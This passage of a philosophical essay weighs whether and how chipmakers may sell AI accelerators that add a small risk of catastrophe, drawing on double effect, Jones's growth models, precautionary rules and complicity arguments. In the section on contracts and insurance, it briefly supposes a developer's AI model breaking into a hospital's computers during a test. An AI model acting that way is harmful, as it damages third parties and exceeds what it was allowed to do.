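A cutoff also fails when people take the same small risk many times. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each of many components has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a disaster, and there are many reactors, a disaster will come fairly soon. A chipmaker that ignored any risk below one in a billion per chip would face the same problem. If it sold 5 million chips a year, each just under that line, together they would add about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and more than 9% over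 20 years.

It makes more sense to judge the whole sales policy, as with Uniacke's bartender. One could still apply a cutoff to the policy's total risk, but the same problem would recur across the industry, since ten chipmakers might each stay just below the cutoff while their combined risk went far above it.

A company's sales can also be proportionate in total even when one of them is not. Suppose the year's 5 million chips add one in a million to the risk of catastrophe, which is low enough for the sales to be proportionate overall, but 90% of that added risk comes from 500,000 chips sold for a single reckless training run. The expected loss from those chips is about $148,000 each, nearly five times their benefit, compared with about $1,800 for each of the others. Someone who looked only at the total would approve the reckless sale, even though the company could refuse it and keep most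 of the good. Making that sale would violate the requirement that an agent avoid a bad effect when the good is available without it.

A seller therefore needs to estimate the risk per sale for each kind of customer and add it up across all sales of that kind. The result is still rough, because nobody can test how a civilization fails. Aircraft engineers work with probabilities of one in a million and smaller, but they can test parts until they break. I would trust the method to show that a 0.1% risk is intolerable in the worked example, but not to distinguish one in a million from three in a million.

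### Dangers that AI might reduce

More computing could also make some catastrophes less likely, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines before a pandemic spreads. Δp should then be the net change. If a year's sales raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by three in a million and lowered the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by two in a million, Δp would be one in a million and the sales would pass.

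The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make a broader version of this argument, which Jones summarizes. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what it should on protection. If so, faster growth may be safer because it would end that period sooner.

Recent forecasts give this argument little support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert who assumed rapid progress gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. Assuming slow progress, the experts put the AI risk at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. That implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5 points. Subtracting medians is crude, but these figures don't suggest that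 experts expect rapid AI progress to make other risks much smaller.

The argument also supports sales to some customers more strongly than to others. If selling chips to a vaccine laboratory lowers the risk of a pandemic, that is a reason to sell to the laboratory. It doesn't justify selling to a reckless developer unless the developer's model would be needed for the vaccines.

### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

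In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He starts with a simple case in which each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

The decision depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. A 1% yearly risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using. A 2% yearly risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so society should never start using it. Jones says he "completely made up" these two risk levels for illustration.

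Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should eventually stop using the AI, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists represent with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person already is. Society should use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

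In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. In return, annual growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which doubles average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, and an AI that makes consumption infinite. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
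|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a modest risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the years gained from lower mortality are in the same units as the years lost to extinction. When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion, which has the same form as the mugger's offer, unappealing.

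Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises it from 30% to 91%, because many more people are alive in each future generation. The 91% figure will not persuade someone who doubts that a larger population makes the world better.

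Experts expect much smaller benefits than Jones assumed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. With γ at 2, putting 5% growth into Jones's formula lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 3%. If the death rate also falls by a tenth, which roughly matches the life expectancy forecast, the acceptable risk is about 8%.

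These figures are still thousands of times higher than the 1.8 in a million in the worked example, because Jones counts a permanent rise in growth for everyone as the benefit. At the example's prices, offsetting a 4.9% chance of losing $82 quadrillion would take a benefit of about $4 quadrillion. If a year's chips produced a thousandth of that benefit, each chip would do about $800,000 of good, not $30,000. A chipmaker could therefore accept far more risk if its chips produced such growth, but it can't use Jones's percentages as the risk limit for its own sales while assuming that each chip does only $30,000 of good.

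Jones also leaves out the choice that matters most in practice, which is whether to wait and make AI safer before using it. He says his calculations apply once waiting can't lower the risk any further. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and they would want lower limits.

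In a later paper, Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is 1% and spending could halve it, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, even with no weight on future generations, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

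Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. In the worked example, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $16,400 per chip if the sales raised the risk of catastrophe by one in a million. If they raised it by one in a thousand, the tax would be $16.4 million per chip, and nobody would buy the chips.

### Limits, fair exchanges and precaution

Some people think that multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its harm is the wrong way to decide whether to risk it. Safety regulators often set limits on risk instead. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable for an individual, and one in 10,000 as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. If a year's chip sales added one in a million to everyone's risk of death, the added risk would be broadly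 acceptable by this standard, but an added risk of 0.1% would be ten times the upper limit.

A limit like this is easy to state and doesn't require anyone to put a price on life. The main objection is that it treats a risk to a village the same as a risk to the world. A one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 1,000 people living near a factory amounts to a thousandth of an expected death, but the same risk for everyone alive amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. The British regulator has a separate limit for large accidents, under which a plant should have no more than a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of killing 50 or more people. For an accident that killed exactly 50, that works out to 0.01 expected deaths a year. Holding expected deaths to that level would limit the risk of killing everyone to about one in a trillion a year. The regulator never meant its rule for extinction, but the result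 shows that the permitted risk depends heavily on which limit a seller picks.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, objects to adding up everyone's risks and benefits because one person's gain can then offset a danger to someone who gains nothing. He starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override that right only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving is an example, since motorists endanger one another but nearly everyone benefits from the roads, including most people who don't drive.

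Under Hansson's rule, a chipmaker couldn't justify a risk to a farmer who never uses AI by pointing to its shareholders' profits. It would have to show what the farmer gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect rapid AI progress to do little for growth in developing economies. But they expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. A farmer in a country with a lot of malaria might therefore have more to gain from AI than a healthy software engineer in California.

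Hansson's rule is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a fair system and how much of life it includes. If the system is AI alone, a few people who gain nothing from it could block any sale that exposed them to the slightest risk. If it is modern technology as a whole, almost everyone benefits, and the rule may permit far too much. Still, his question is a useful check when the total benefits outweigh the total risks, because the totals don't show who bears the risks.

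Precautionary rules are meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. By analogy, a chipmaker couldn't refuse to take cheap precautions just because experts disagree about AI. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the chipmaker should make a sale once those precautions are in place. A stronger rule would require the seller to prove that the sale was safe before making it.

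Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that strong precautionary rules forbid every option, because there are usually risks on all sides. Selling a chip might contribute to an AI catastrophe, but refusing to sell it might delay a treatment or a vaccine. A rule that required the seller to prove its choice was safe would therefore forbid both.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this by limiting when the rule applies. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, some options could end in an unacceptable disaster, and they care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk. AI arguably meets the first two conditions but often fails the third, because people with tuberculosis, for example, would care a great deal about a cure. Gardiner's rule would count most clearly against a hasty training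 run whose only benefit was putting a slightly better chatbot on sale a few months before a rival's.

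## Which benefits count, and what precautions does a seller owe?

The worked example assumed that each accelerator brings the world $30,000 of benefit, but it did not specify who receives it. Suppose $20,000 is profit for the chipmaker and $10,000 goes to everyone else. If the year's sales add one in a million to the risk of catastrophe, the expected loss is still $16,400 per accelerator. The benefit then exceeds the expected loss only if the chipmaker may count its own profit.

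### Can profit be a proportionate reason?

Suppose a garment maker dumps dye into a river to avoid the cost of treating it, and people downstream drink the water. The company doesn't intend to hurt them, so the question is whether saving money is a serious enough reason to dump the dye. Perhaps it is if the dye only tints the water for an hour each week, but it plainly isn't if the dye makes children ill.

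Profit counts for something, since it pays pensions and keeps factories open. In their chapter on war and business, Reichberg and Syse accept that a company may aim at profit but deny that it may be the company's ultimate goal. They compare business to medicine, since nobody would say that the purpose of medicine is the good of the physician. If profit were the ultimate goal, they argue, it could override basic human rights.

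This claim concerns what companies should aim at, not how much a given profit weighs against a given harm. The fairest rule is probably to value profit for what it does for people and give it no extra weight for being the seller's own. Under that rule, the chipmaker may count its $20,000, but it should expect bystanders to ask why they must bear a risk worth taking only for its shareholders.

Deon Rossouw, a South African philosopher writing in the same book, doubts that double effect can apply to business exactly as it applies to war. A just war aims at self-defense or a lasting peace, whereas a business, according to Rossouw, exists to create value for its customers, workers and neighbors as well as its shareholders, and can do so only while it stays profitable. He therefore thinks the duty to limit side effects can require a company to accept lower profits but not to risk its survival.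 If the company can't limit the harm without that risk, it may have to close or move the operation.

That last provision matters because a garment maker that can survive only by poisoning people ought to go out of business. Large chipmakers are far from depending on harmful sales to survive. In the quarter when the US government began requiring licenses for the H20, Nvidia took its $4.5 billion charge and still made a net profit of $18.8 billion. It could hardly claim that turning away one reckless customer would ruin it, though a start-up with a single large buyer might be able to.

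### Whose benefits may the seller count?

A chipmaker will usually defend its sales by pointing to the good its customers do. In Mangan's version of the doctrine, the agent must intend the good effect, so a strict reader could object that a company interested only in revenue can't cite medical research as its reason for selling.

The objection is partly mistaken. Customers pay for chips because the chips are useful, so a chipmaker that wants their money also intends its chips to be useful to them, just as a baker who works only for money still intends people to eat the bread. This covers the benefits that customers pay for, but not benefits the chipmaker never considered, such as the help a developer's model might someday give malaria patients.

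Even so, a cure is worth just as much to the patient whatever the chipmaker intended. The chipmaker's motives affect how much credit it deserves, but it would be odd to leave the patients out when judging whether the sale should go ahead. However, the chipmaker can't count distant benefits while ignoring equally distant harms. If a new drug and a new pathogen are both three decisions away from the sale, it can't take credit for the drug and deny responsibility for the pathogen.

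A seller also can't justify a sale by the good it does in other ways. In her own chapter, Bomann-Larsen says that a polluting company shouldn't build a hospital unless it is also prepared to deal with the pollution. A chipmaker that gave $1 billion to malaria charities would do a great deal of good, but this wouldn't justify supplying a reckless training run, because it could give the money without making the sale.

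Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe have never agreed to the risk, and some will gain nothing from AI. In Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen's version of double effect for business, a company must be able to justify its side effects to the people who suffer them, not only to itself. They say a company might, for example, justify layoffs to its workers if keeping them on would devastate both the company and the national economy. They say it cannot justify letting people die in this way.

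A standard that ruled out every risk of death would rule out trucks and power stations. In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, a study of the arms trade, Christensen argues for a more workable one, that people have a right to adequate security but not to as much security as possible. A wealthy mother in a safe neighborhood who locks her doors and installs an alarm doesn't also owe her child a security guard. By the same reasoning, bystanders can't demand that a chipmaker reduce their risk to zero.

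Christensen also thinks there are limits to what a good cause can justify. Someone driving a dying man to the hospital may take more risks, but he must still look out for other people on the road. A mother whose child needs a new heart may not kill a stranger to get one, even though one life would be saved for the one lost. A chipmaker whose chips really would save a million patients is in the driver's position. It may accept more risk than one whose chips only improve a chatbot, but it may not justify a risk merely by showing that its chips would save more lives than they take.

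Almost everyone on the road might one day need a fast trip to the hospital, so they have a reason to accept the driver's practice. The chipmaker lacks this advantage. A company could ask the people it endangers whether they would accept its reasons. Rossouw's second objection to copying the rules of war is that a company can usually talk to those it might harm, while a general can't consult the people he is about to bomb. A company that decides alone will tend to mistake its own standards for everybody's.

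A chipmaker can't consult eight billion people, but it could publish the conditions on which it helps to finance training runs. Reichberg and Syse apply a similar idea to companies entering countries where human rights abuses are common, which would announce their goals and plans in advance so that others can object. Publishing the conditions wouldn't amount to getting anyone's consent, but it would let outsiders point to risks, and to people who would lose out, that the company had not considered.

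### "If we don't sell, somebody else will"

Sellers of dangerous goods often say that refusing a customer would change nothing, because a rival would make the sale. Reichberg and Syse object that if this argument worked, an act would be wrong only when nobody else was willing to do it, which they consider an intolerably weak idea of wrongness. They also reject the assumption that a company must either do the harmful thing or watch someone else do it, since it could instead change how it operates, warn people, or try to offset the harm.

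Their first objection is decisive when the sale is wrong regardless of its results. Equipping a man who has announced that he will release a pathogen would be wrong even if ten other firms would do it. The objection is weaker when a sale is wrong only because it adds risk, since it adds none if a rival would supply identical chips on the same day. Grisez, too, thinks it matters whether refusing would prevent the wrong.

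A seller can honestly use the defense that others would sell anyway only if it would stop selling once its sales did make a difference. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* distinguishes conditional exporters, who sell only when the sale is unlikely to make a difference, from unconditional exporters, who sell regardless. For an unconditional exporter, the fact that others would sell is an excuse rather than a reason for selling, and its sales show a callous attitude to the people the weapons may hurt.

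Christensen argues that conditional sales can also cause "expressive harm", because victims who see a foreign government arming their oppressor can reasonably conclude that it doesn't care about them. Rival sellers' offers and invitations to arms fairs don't replace one another as sales do. If three governments invite a tyrant to their fairs, each invitation insults his victims, even if he buys from only one government.

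This argument is less persuasive for accelerators. A tyrant's victims know who they are and what the weapons are for, whereas a frontier developer isn't trying to hurt anybody. Someone who learned that a chipmaker had courted a reckless developer might reasonably feel disregarded, but the insult would matter much less than the danger. The distinction between exporters is more useful. We can ask a chipmaker that relies on the replacement argument whether it would turn the developer away if it were the only supplier.

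The argument that a rival would supply the buyer anyway also has to be true of the particular market. Suppose chips are scarce, and a chipmaker refuses to sell a developer 100,000 accelerators for a reckless run. A rival has 20,000 to spare. The first chipmaker sells its 100,000 to other customers, some of whom had planned to buy from the rival, which frees another 40,000 of the rival's chips. The developer then gets 60,000 chips from the rival. If the risk is proportional to the number of chips, the refusal has reduced it by 40%.

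Partial replacement by a rival makes a disproportionate sale less harmful but not proportionate, because it reduces the benefit too. If the rival would have supplied 60,000 chips, those chips would have done most of the good as well as most of the harm, so the chipmaker should discount both by 60%. In the earlier example of the reckless run, each chip carried an expected loss of about $148,000 and a benefit of $30,000. After the discount, the loss is about $59,000 and the benefit is $12,000, so the loss is still nearly five times the benefit.

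Scarcity weakens the argument in another way, because the chipmaker can sell the refused chips to someone else at nearly the same price and so loses little by refusing. In a glut, refusing loses the chipmaker the most money. It also achieves the least, because rivals have enough stock to replace almost the whole order.

Even in a glut, an extra seller can make a difference. Christensen points out that competition between arms suppliers lowers prices, so a regime gets more weapons for its money. If a developer has $3 billion to spend and a second bidder drives the price of an accelerator chip from $30,000 down to $25,000, the developer can buy 120,000 chips instead of 100,000. A seller can also make a difference by offering a better product. A chipmaker that tells investors its chips are years ahead can't consistently tell critics that a rival's chips would have done just as well.

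Christensen adds that a country that sells arms to a regime loses any chance of persuading other countries not to. Persuasion should be easier among a handful of chip designers than among hundreds of merchants. However, competitors that agree to boycott a customer may break competition law, so they might need a government to make the rule for them. Christensen concedes that lower prices weaken the argument about prices in one way, since they also leave less money for the oppressive states that export arms.

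### Small shares of a large harm

If three chipmakers supply a reckless run, each may be able to say truthfully that the other two would have covered its share, even though all of the run's chips come from the three of them.

In *Market Complicity and Christian Ethics*, the Catholic priest and ethicist Barrera studies harms of this kind. For example, livestock farmers' combined overuse of antibiotics in animal feed has made lifesaving drugs less effective, though no single farm makes a noticeable difference. Barrera holds that people remain accountable for such contributions even when they are tiny or the harm would have happened without them. He separates "hard" complicity, which is direct and unjustifiable, from "soft" complicity, in which people unavoidably add to a harm by taking part in ordinary economic life. Soft complicity need not be blameworthy in itself, but it brings a duty to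 relieve the worst effects.

Farrell (2019) explains in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?* that Barrera takes his grounds for this from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Discussing the bombing of Dresden in 1945, Kutz holds everyone who intentionally took part accountable for the destruction, whether or not their own part made any difference. Buyers and sellers have no common mission, but Barrera argues that they intend something similar, because they mean to profit from the market and keep it going while knowing how it works.

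Farrell objects that this makes everybody responsible, however careful they are. He would hold people responsible only for harms they could foresee and avoid. If you light a candle to read by and someone uses it to light another candle, what happens next is outside your purpose. But if you see someone using your candle to light a stick of dynamite near other people, you have a duty to stop him.

This is the better account of blame, and it doesn't excuse the chipmaker. Farrell excuses ordinary shoppers because they buy too many things to investigate how each was made. A chipmaker negotiating a multibillion-dollar order can investigate, because it has few customers of that size, engineers who understand the customer's work, and months to ask questions. When it supplies a cloud company with thousands of users, it is more like the shopper, at least until it learns what one of those users is doing.

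Farrell thinks we should help the victims of harms for which we aren't to blame, out of solidarity, and that we will often have to choose some causes over others. But a chipmaker that can foresee and reduce a danger its own sales create isn't free to choose a more appealing cause, though it might prefer to see its safety work as generosity.

### Walzer's second intention

Walzer thought the proportionality condition was too weak to stop double effect from becoming a "blanket justification" for killing civilians. He therefore required the agent to aim both to achieve the good effect and to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, accepting risk or loss to do so. One of his examples is the Free French pilots who bombed military targets in occupied France. They flew low to hit their targets more accurately, which spared French civilians but put the pilots in greater danger.

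Bomann-Larsen argues that agents can prove they don't intend the harm only by making this effort. That goes too far, since a seller who makes no effort out of laziness may still not want anyone to get hurt. But the effort is good evidence, because a company that pays to reduce a danger can't easily be relying on that danger.

Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen's 2004 version of double effect for business builds on Walzer's requirement. It keeps the means principle, the proportionality condition and the duty to minimize side effects, and adds that a company must consult the people its work may affect and assess the risks, both beforehand and as the work goes on.

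They read the means principle broadly enough to cover a company that benefits from other people's wrongdoing, and say such a company must work against that wrongdoing. A chipmaker that sells 30,000 extra accelerators because a developer skips its tests would therefore have to push for those tests and lose the extra sales, even if it never intended the developer to skip them.

Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen require measures to minimize harm "even if these are costly", but a seller still needs to know roughly how much to spend. In the worked example, if the year's sales add one in a million to the risk, a measure that removes a tenth of that added risk is worth roughly up to $1,640 per chip, or $8.2 billion a year. The sales were already proportionate without the measure, but on Walzer's view the chipmaker would still act wrongly if it skipped a $100 precaution that removed as much risk.

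An arms maker that says it takes no account of how customers use its weapons fails this requirement even if no customer ever misuses them, because it has made no attempt to reduce a harm it can foresee. Reichberg and Syse deny that lax laws excuse a company that employs children or pollutes drinking water, and the same should hold for an arms maker whose government licenses its exports under lax rules. Bomann-Larsen thinks the arms industry should be the first to welcome limits on who can buy its products, and suspects that it doesn't because they would reduce its profits.

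It is harder for a chipmaker than for an arms maker to detect harmful uses of its product, because most uses of an accelerator are harmless and different uses look much alike from outside. This affects which precautions will work, but it doesn't remove the chipmaker's duty to take them.

### What a chipmaker could do

A seller of AI chips can check its customers by asking who owns the buyer, where the chips will go and what they are for. Such checks have missed a lot. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Banks have had similar trouble detecting criminals' money. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol estimated that the rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances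 and cost more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

Both estimates are uncertain, because nobody can count what inspectors never find. Large clusters of chips should be easier to trace than money, since they need buildings and a lot of electricity. The objection to strict checks is that they burden honest buyers, and a small university laboratory may find the paperwork harder than a smuggler with a shell company does. It would make sense to keep checks light for someone buying ten chips and make them strict for someone buying 10,000.

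Identity checks do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe caused by a reckless developer, because everyone knows who the frontier developers are. The chipmaker would have to ask about the training run itself, including what tests the developer will do and what results would make it stop.

The chipmaker could then write the answers into the contract. Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio limits whose hardware the site may hold, and AMD's agreement ties OpenAI's right to buy shares to the number of chips OpenAI installs. Companies that can negotiate such terms could also make deliveries depend on an outside evaluator's review. The main drawbacks would be delay and perhaps smaller orders.

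A chipmaker may object that it isn't competent to judge safety tests. An evaluator such as METR could judge them instead, but METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A developer could therefore meet every term of the contract and still be dangerous. The terms would do more to prevent obvious carelessness, such as starting a training run before anyone has tested the previous model.

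Enforcement is another difficulty. Christensen notes that a country that sends troops to help rebels can call them home if the rebels start killing civilians, but a country that has sent weapons can't get them back. He imagines weapons that the supplier could destroy remotely. A chipmaker has a less drastic option if it delivers in stages or rents out computing time, because it can stop the next shipment or end the rental. But renting also gives the chips' owner more power over customers who have done nothing wrong.

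A contract can also cover harm that happens despite the precautions. Gould argues in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* that double effect is too permissive and that even permissible injuries call for reparation. If a developer's model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, insurance could pay for the damage, and insurers might charge careless developers more. But insurance can't replace preventing a catastrophe, because nobody could compensate the victims.

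Location verification checks roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a server whose location is known. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than about 1,500 kilometers away. Recent accelerators already hold such keys, so most of the cost is in software and servers.

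Location verification could expose chips that a buyer had moved to another continent. A smuggler could keep them offline, but a chip that stops responding would give the seller a reason to investigate. Customers may object to being watched. Like identity checks, location verification would do little to prevent recklessness, since a developer could carry out a dangerous run at the location it had declared.

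A seller should refuse the sale when no other precaution would make the danger proportionate to the benefits. If the seller is a chipmaker, refusing does less good the more fully rivals can replace its chips. The chipmaker might try to withhold only the chips meant for a reckless training run and keep supplying those that run finished models, but the AI developer could often move chips from one job to the other. The chipmaker might therefore need to stop all further deliveries until the developer had done its tests, which would also stop some useful work.

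A chipmaker may prefer to keep a careless developer as a customer so that it can influence the developer's conduct. Foreign companies made a similar case for staying in South Africa under apartheid. Rossouw describes the principles that the minister Leon Sullivan set for these companies, which were to avoid discrimination in their own operations, press the government to end it, and leave if they hadn't obtained the reforms by a fixed date. A chipmaker that says it can do more good by keeping a careless customer could also set a date to stop selling if the customer hasn't improved.

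## Should the verdict depend on intention at all?

Outsiders can check a chipmaker's contracts and location software far more easily than its owner's reasons for selling. Several philosophers think those reasons don't affect whether the sale is permissible.

Suppose two chipmakers, each with a single owner, sell a frontier developer the same number of accelerators, on the same terms and after the same checks, so that each sale adds the same small risk of catastrophe. One owner doesn't care about the risk, while the other regrets it but sells anyway. Both sales endanger everyone else equally, so it would be strange if only the regretful owner's sale were permissible.

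The doctrine of double effect doesn't distinguish between the indifferent owner and the regretful one, because neither intends a catastrophe. Indifference and regret are attitudes to a side effect, and an owner can have either without changing the plan. The doctrine does distinguish a third owner, who sells on the same terms but, like the speculator, has bet that the developer's model will crash the stock market by killing people. On the usual reading of the doctrine, he acts wrongly even if the other two don't.

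### Judging the sale and judging the seller

*Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé, 2019) quotes an objection from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, a dying patient is in terrible pain that only a lethal dose of morphine can relieve, and the only available doctor wants the patient dead. If the doctor's intention settled whether she may inject it, the patient would have to go on suffering. James Rachels made the same complaint, that "a pure heart cannot make a wrong act right" and an impure one cannot make a right act wrong. By the same reasoning, a hospital that urgently needs accelerators shouldn't have to wait just because the only seller with any in stock has a nasty reason for selling.

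Thomson thinks people confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether doing it shows him to be a bad person. Cavanaugh, in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, describes this as Thomson's central disagreement with Anscombe, who held that intention matters when judging acts.

In the first paper of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), T. M. Scanlon tries to explain the confusion about whether permissibility depends on intention. Suppose a commander asks the Prime Minister whether a raid on a munitions plant is permissible, given that it will also kill civilians and damage public support for the war. It would be absurd for the Prime Minister to reply that it depends on what the commander intends.

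According to Scanlon, moral principles mainly guide people who are deciding what to do, though we can also use them afterwards to criticize how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, we may say later that he put his own profit first. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break it, the right answer would have been that he had promised. The act was wrong because he had promised, and his greed was a fault in his reasoning.

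The same approach can explain cases that seem to support double effect. A driver hears that a car carrying medicine to a dying man has stalled. He may leave it stranded to help another car carrying medicine to five people, but he may not leave it so that the dying man's organs can save five others. A defender of the doctrine would say that the driver intends the death in the second case. Scanlon says that people have a special claim over their own bodies, so the usefulness of a man's organs is no reason to let him die.

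On this view, the third owner can't count his winnings from a crash in favor of the sale. All three owners may sell if the ordinary benefits of the chips justify the sale without those winnings, and otherwise none of them may.

Scanlon admits it is hard to say exactly when a benefit from someone's death counts. In one of Thomson's trolley cases, the side track loops back to the five people on the main track, so a diverted trolley will still kill them unless it hits the man on the loop. Many people think it is permissible to turn the trolley, even though the five survive only because it hits him.

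He also allows that intentions can matter indirectly. If a woman tells a friend about her plans to run for office, the friend acts wrongly by continuing to listen while secretly planning to run for the same post. A chipmaker that helped lawmakers draft a testing rule while planning to defeat it would wrong them in much the same way.

### Is it worse to intend harm than not to care?

The difference between intending and foreseeing may not be very useful even as a guide to character. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley compares two bombers. One agonizes before deciding to kill children to end a war. The other bombs a depot and doesn't care about the children nearby. The second only foresees their deaths, but he might be willing to kill children in many more situations than the first.

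This helps distinguish the first two chipmakers. The owner who is sorry would probably refuse the next order if the risk doubled, or pay for another precaution. The indifferent owner might do neither, so we have reason to trust him or her less, even if both owners made the same permissible sale and neither intends harm.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, accepts that indifference can be as bad as intending harm. She discusses two arsonists from other writers' work. Someone pays Alan to burn down a house, and he knows that a person inside will die. Someone pays Bobby to kill a person by burning down the house they are in. Both regret the death but want the money more. Moschella considers them equally culpable, and thinks this is compatible with the doctrine because intending harm isn't the only way to do something seriously wrong.

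In *Reconsidering Double Effect*, the legal scholar Michael Dorf doubts that critics can separate the act from the agent so neatly. He imagines two generals who order the same lawful raid on a factory. One regrets the civilian deaths, while the other is a sadist who joined the army to cause such deaths but follows the rules to avoid prosecution. Dorf asks how the sadist's motive can make him blameworthy if his order really is permissible.

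That seems hasty, since people can do permissible things for discreditable reasons, such as telling a friend the truth only to hurt her. Dorf makes the stronger and more practical point that someone who wants a harm will tend to persuade himself it is justified. The third owner is therefore a poor judge of whether the risk of his sale is proportionate, and others should check his figures with particular care.

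### Could a good person make this sale?

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that critics such as Thomson misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine. On his account, the doctrine concerns a type of action and the reasons that could justify it, not the motives of the person performing it. An act is permissible if a good agent could do it for a sufficiently worthy end without intending anything illicit as a means. A malicious pilot may therefore bomb a munitions plant, because a good pilot could do so to shorten the war. But a good pilot could not bomb civilians to terrorize the survivors, because that justification requires harming the civilians.

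All three owners therefore get the same verdict. If a good owner could sell the chips for the benefits they bring, the indifferent owner and the one betting on a crash may sell them too. If the developer's planned run is so reckless that no good owner would supply it for those benefits, the second owner's regret doesn't make the sale permissible.

A sale can still fail FitzPatrick's test because of the plan behind it. If a discount requires developers to skip their tests, a good owner couldn't explain offering it without counting on them to do so. That makes the offer suspect, whatever a particular owner feels about it.

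Frugé objects that almost any act could result from either a good or a bad intention. If an act is permissible whenever it could be done with a good intention, it should be impermissible whenever it could be done with a bad one, and the same act would then be both. Frugé sees no reason to give the good intention priority.

One plausible reason, though, is that an act needs only one adequate justification to be permissible, just as a theorem needs only one sound proof, however many bad proofs it also has. The weakness of FitzPatrick's version is that it gives the same verdict as the critics on the third owner. It keeps intention in the doctrine, but the verdict no longer depends on what he actually intends.

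### Does intention change what the seller does?

In *Degrees of Double Effect*, Wedgwood (2009) makes the verdict depend on the seller's actual intention. He holds that, other things being equal, it is worse to bring about a bad result by carrying out an intention to produce it than to bring it about while merely foreseeing it. On this view, intention is part of what a person does, so two sales that look identical from outside can be morally different acts.

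The first two owners still do the same thing in this respect, because neither is acting on an intention to cause a catastrophe. The third owner does something worse. But Wedgwood doesn't make the prohibition absolute, so a large enough benefit could justify even an intended harm.

In the worked example, with an added risk of one in a million, each chip's benefit of $30,000 exceeded its expected loss of $16,400. Suppose, for illustration, that an intended harm counts twice as heavily as a foreseen one. The loss would then count as $32,800 for the third owner, more than the benefit, so his sales would fail while the other two owners' sales would pass.

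Thomson would probably find that absurd, because the customers need the chips just as much whoever sells them. A defender could answer that the third owner should cancel his bet, or let someone else run the company. If neither were possible and a hospital's need were urgent enough, Wedgwood's version could permit the sale.

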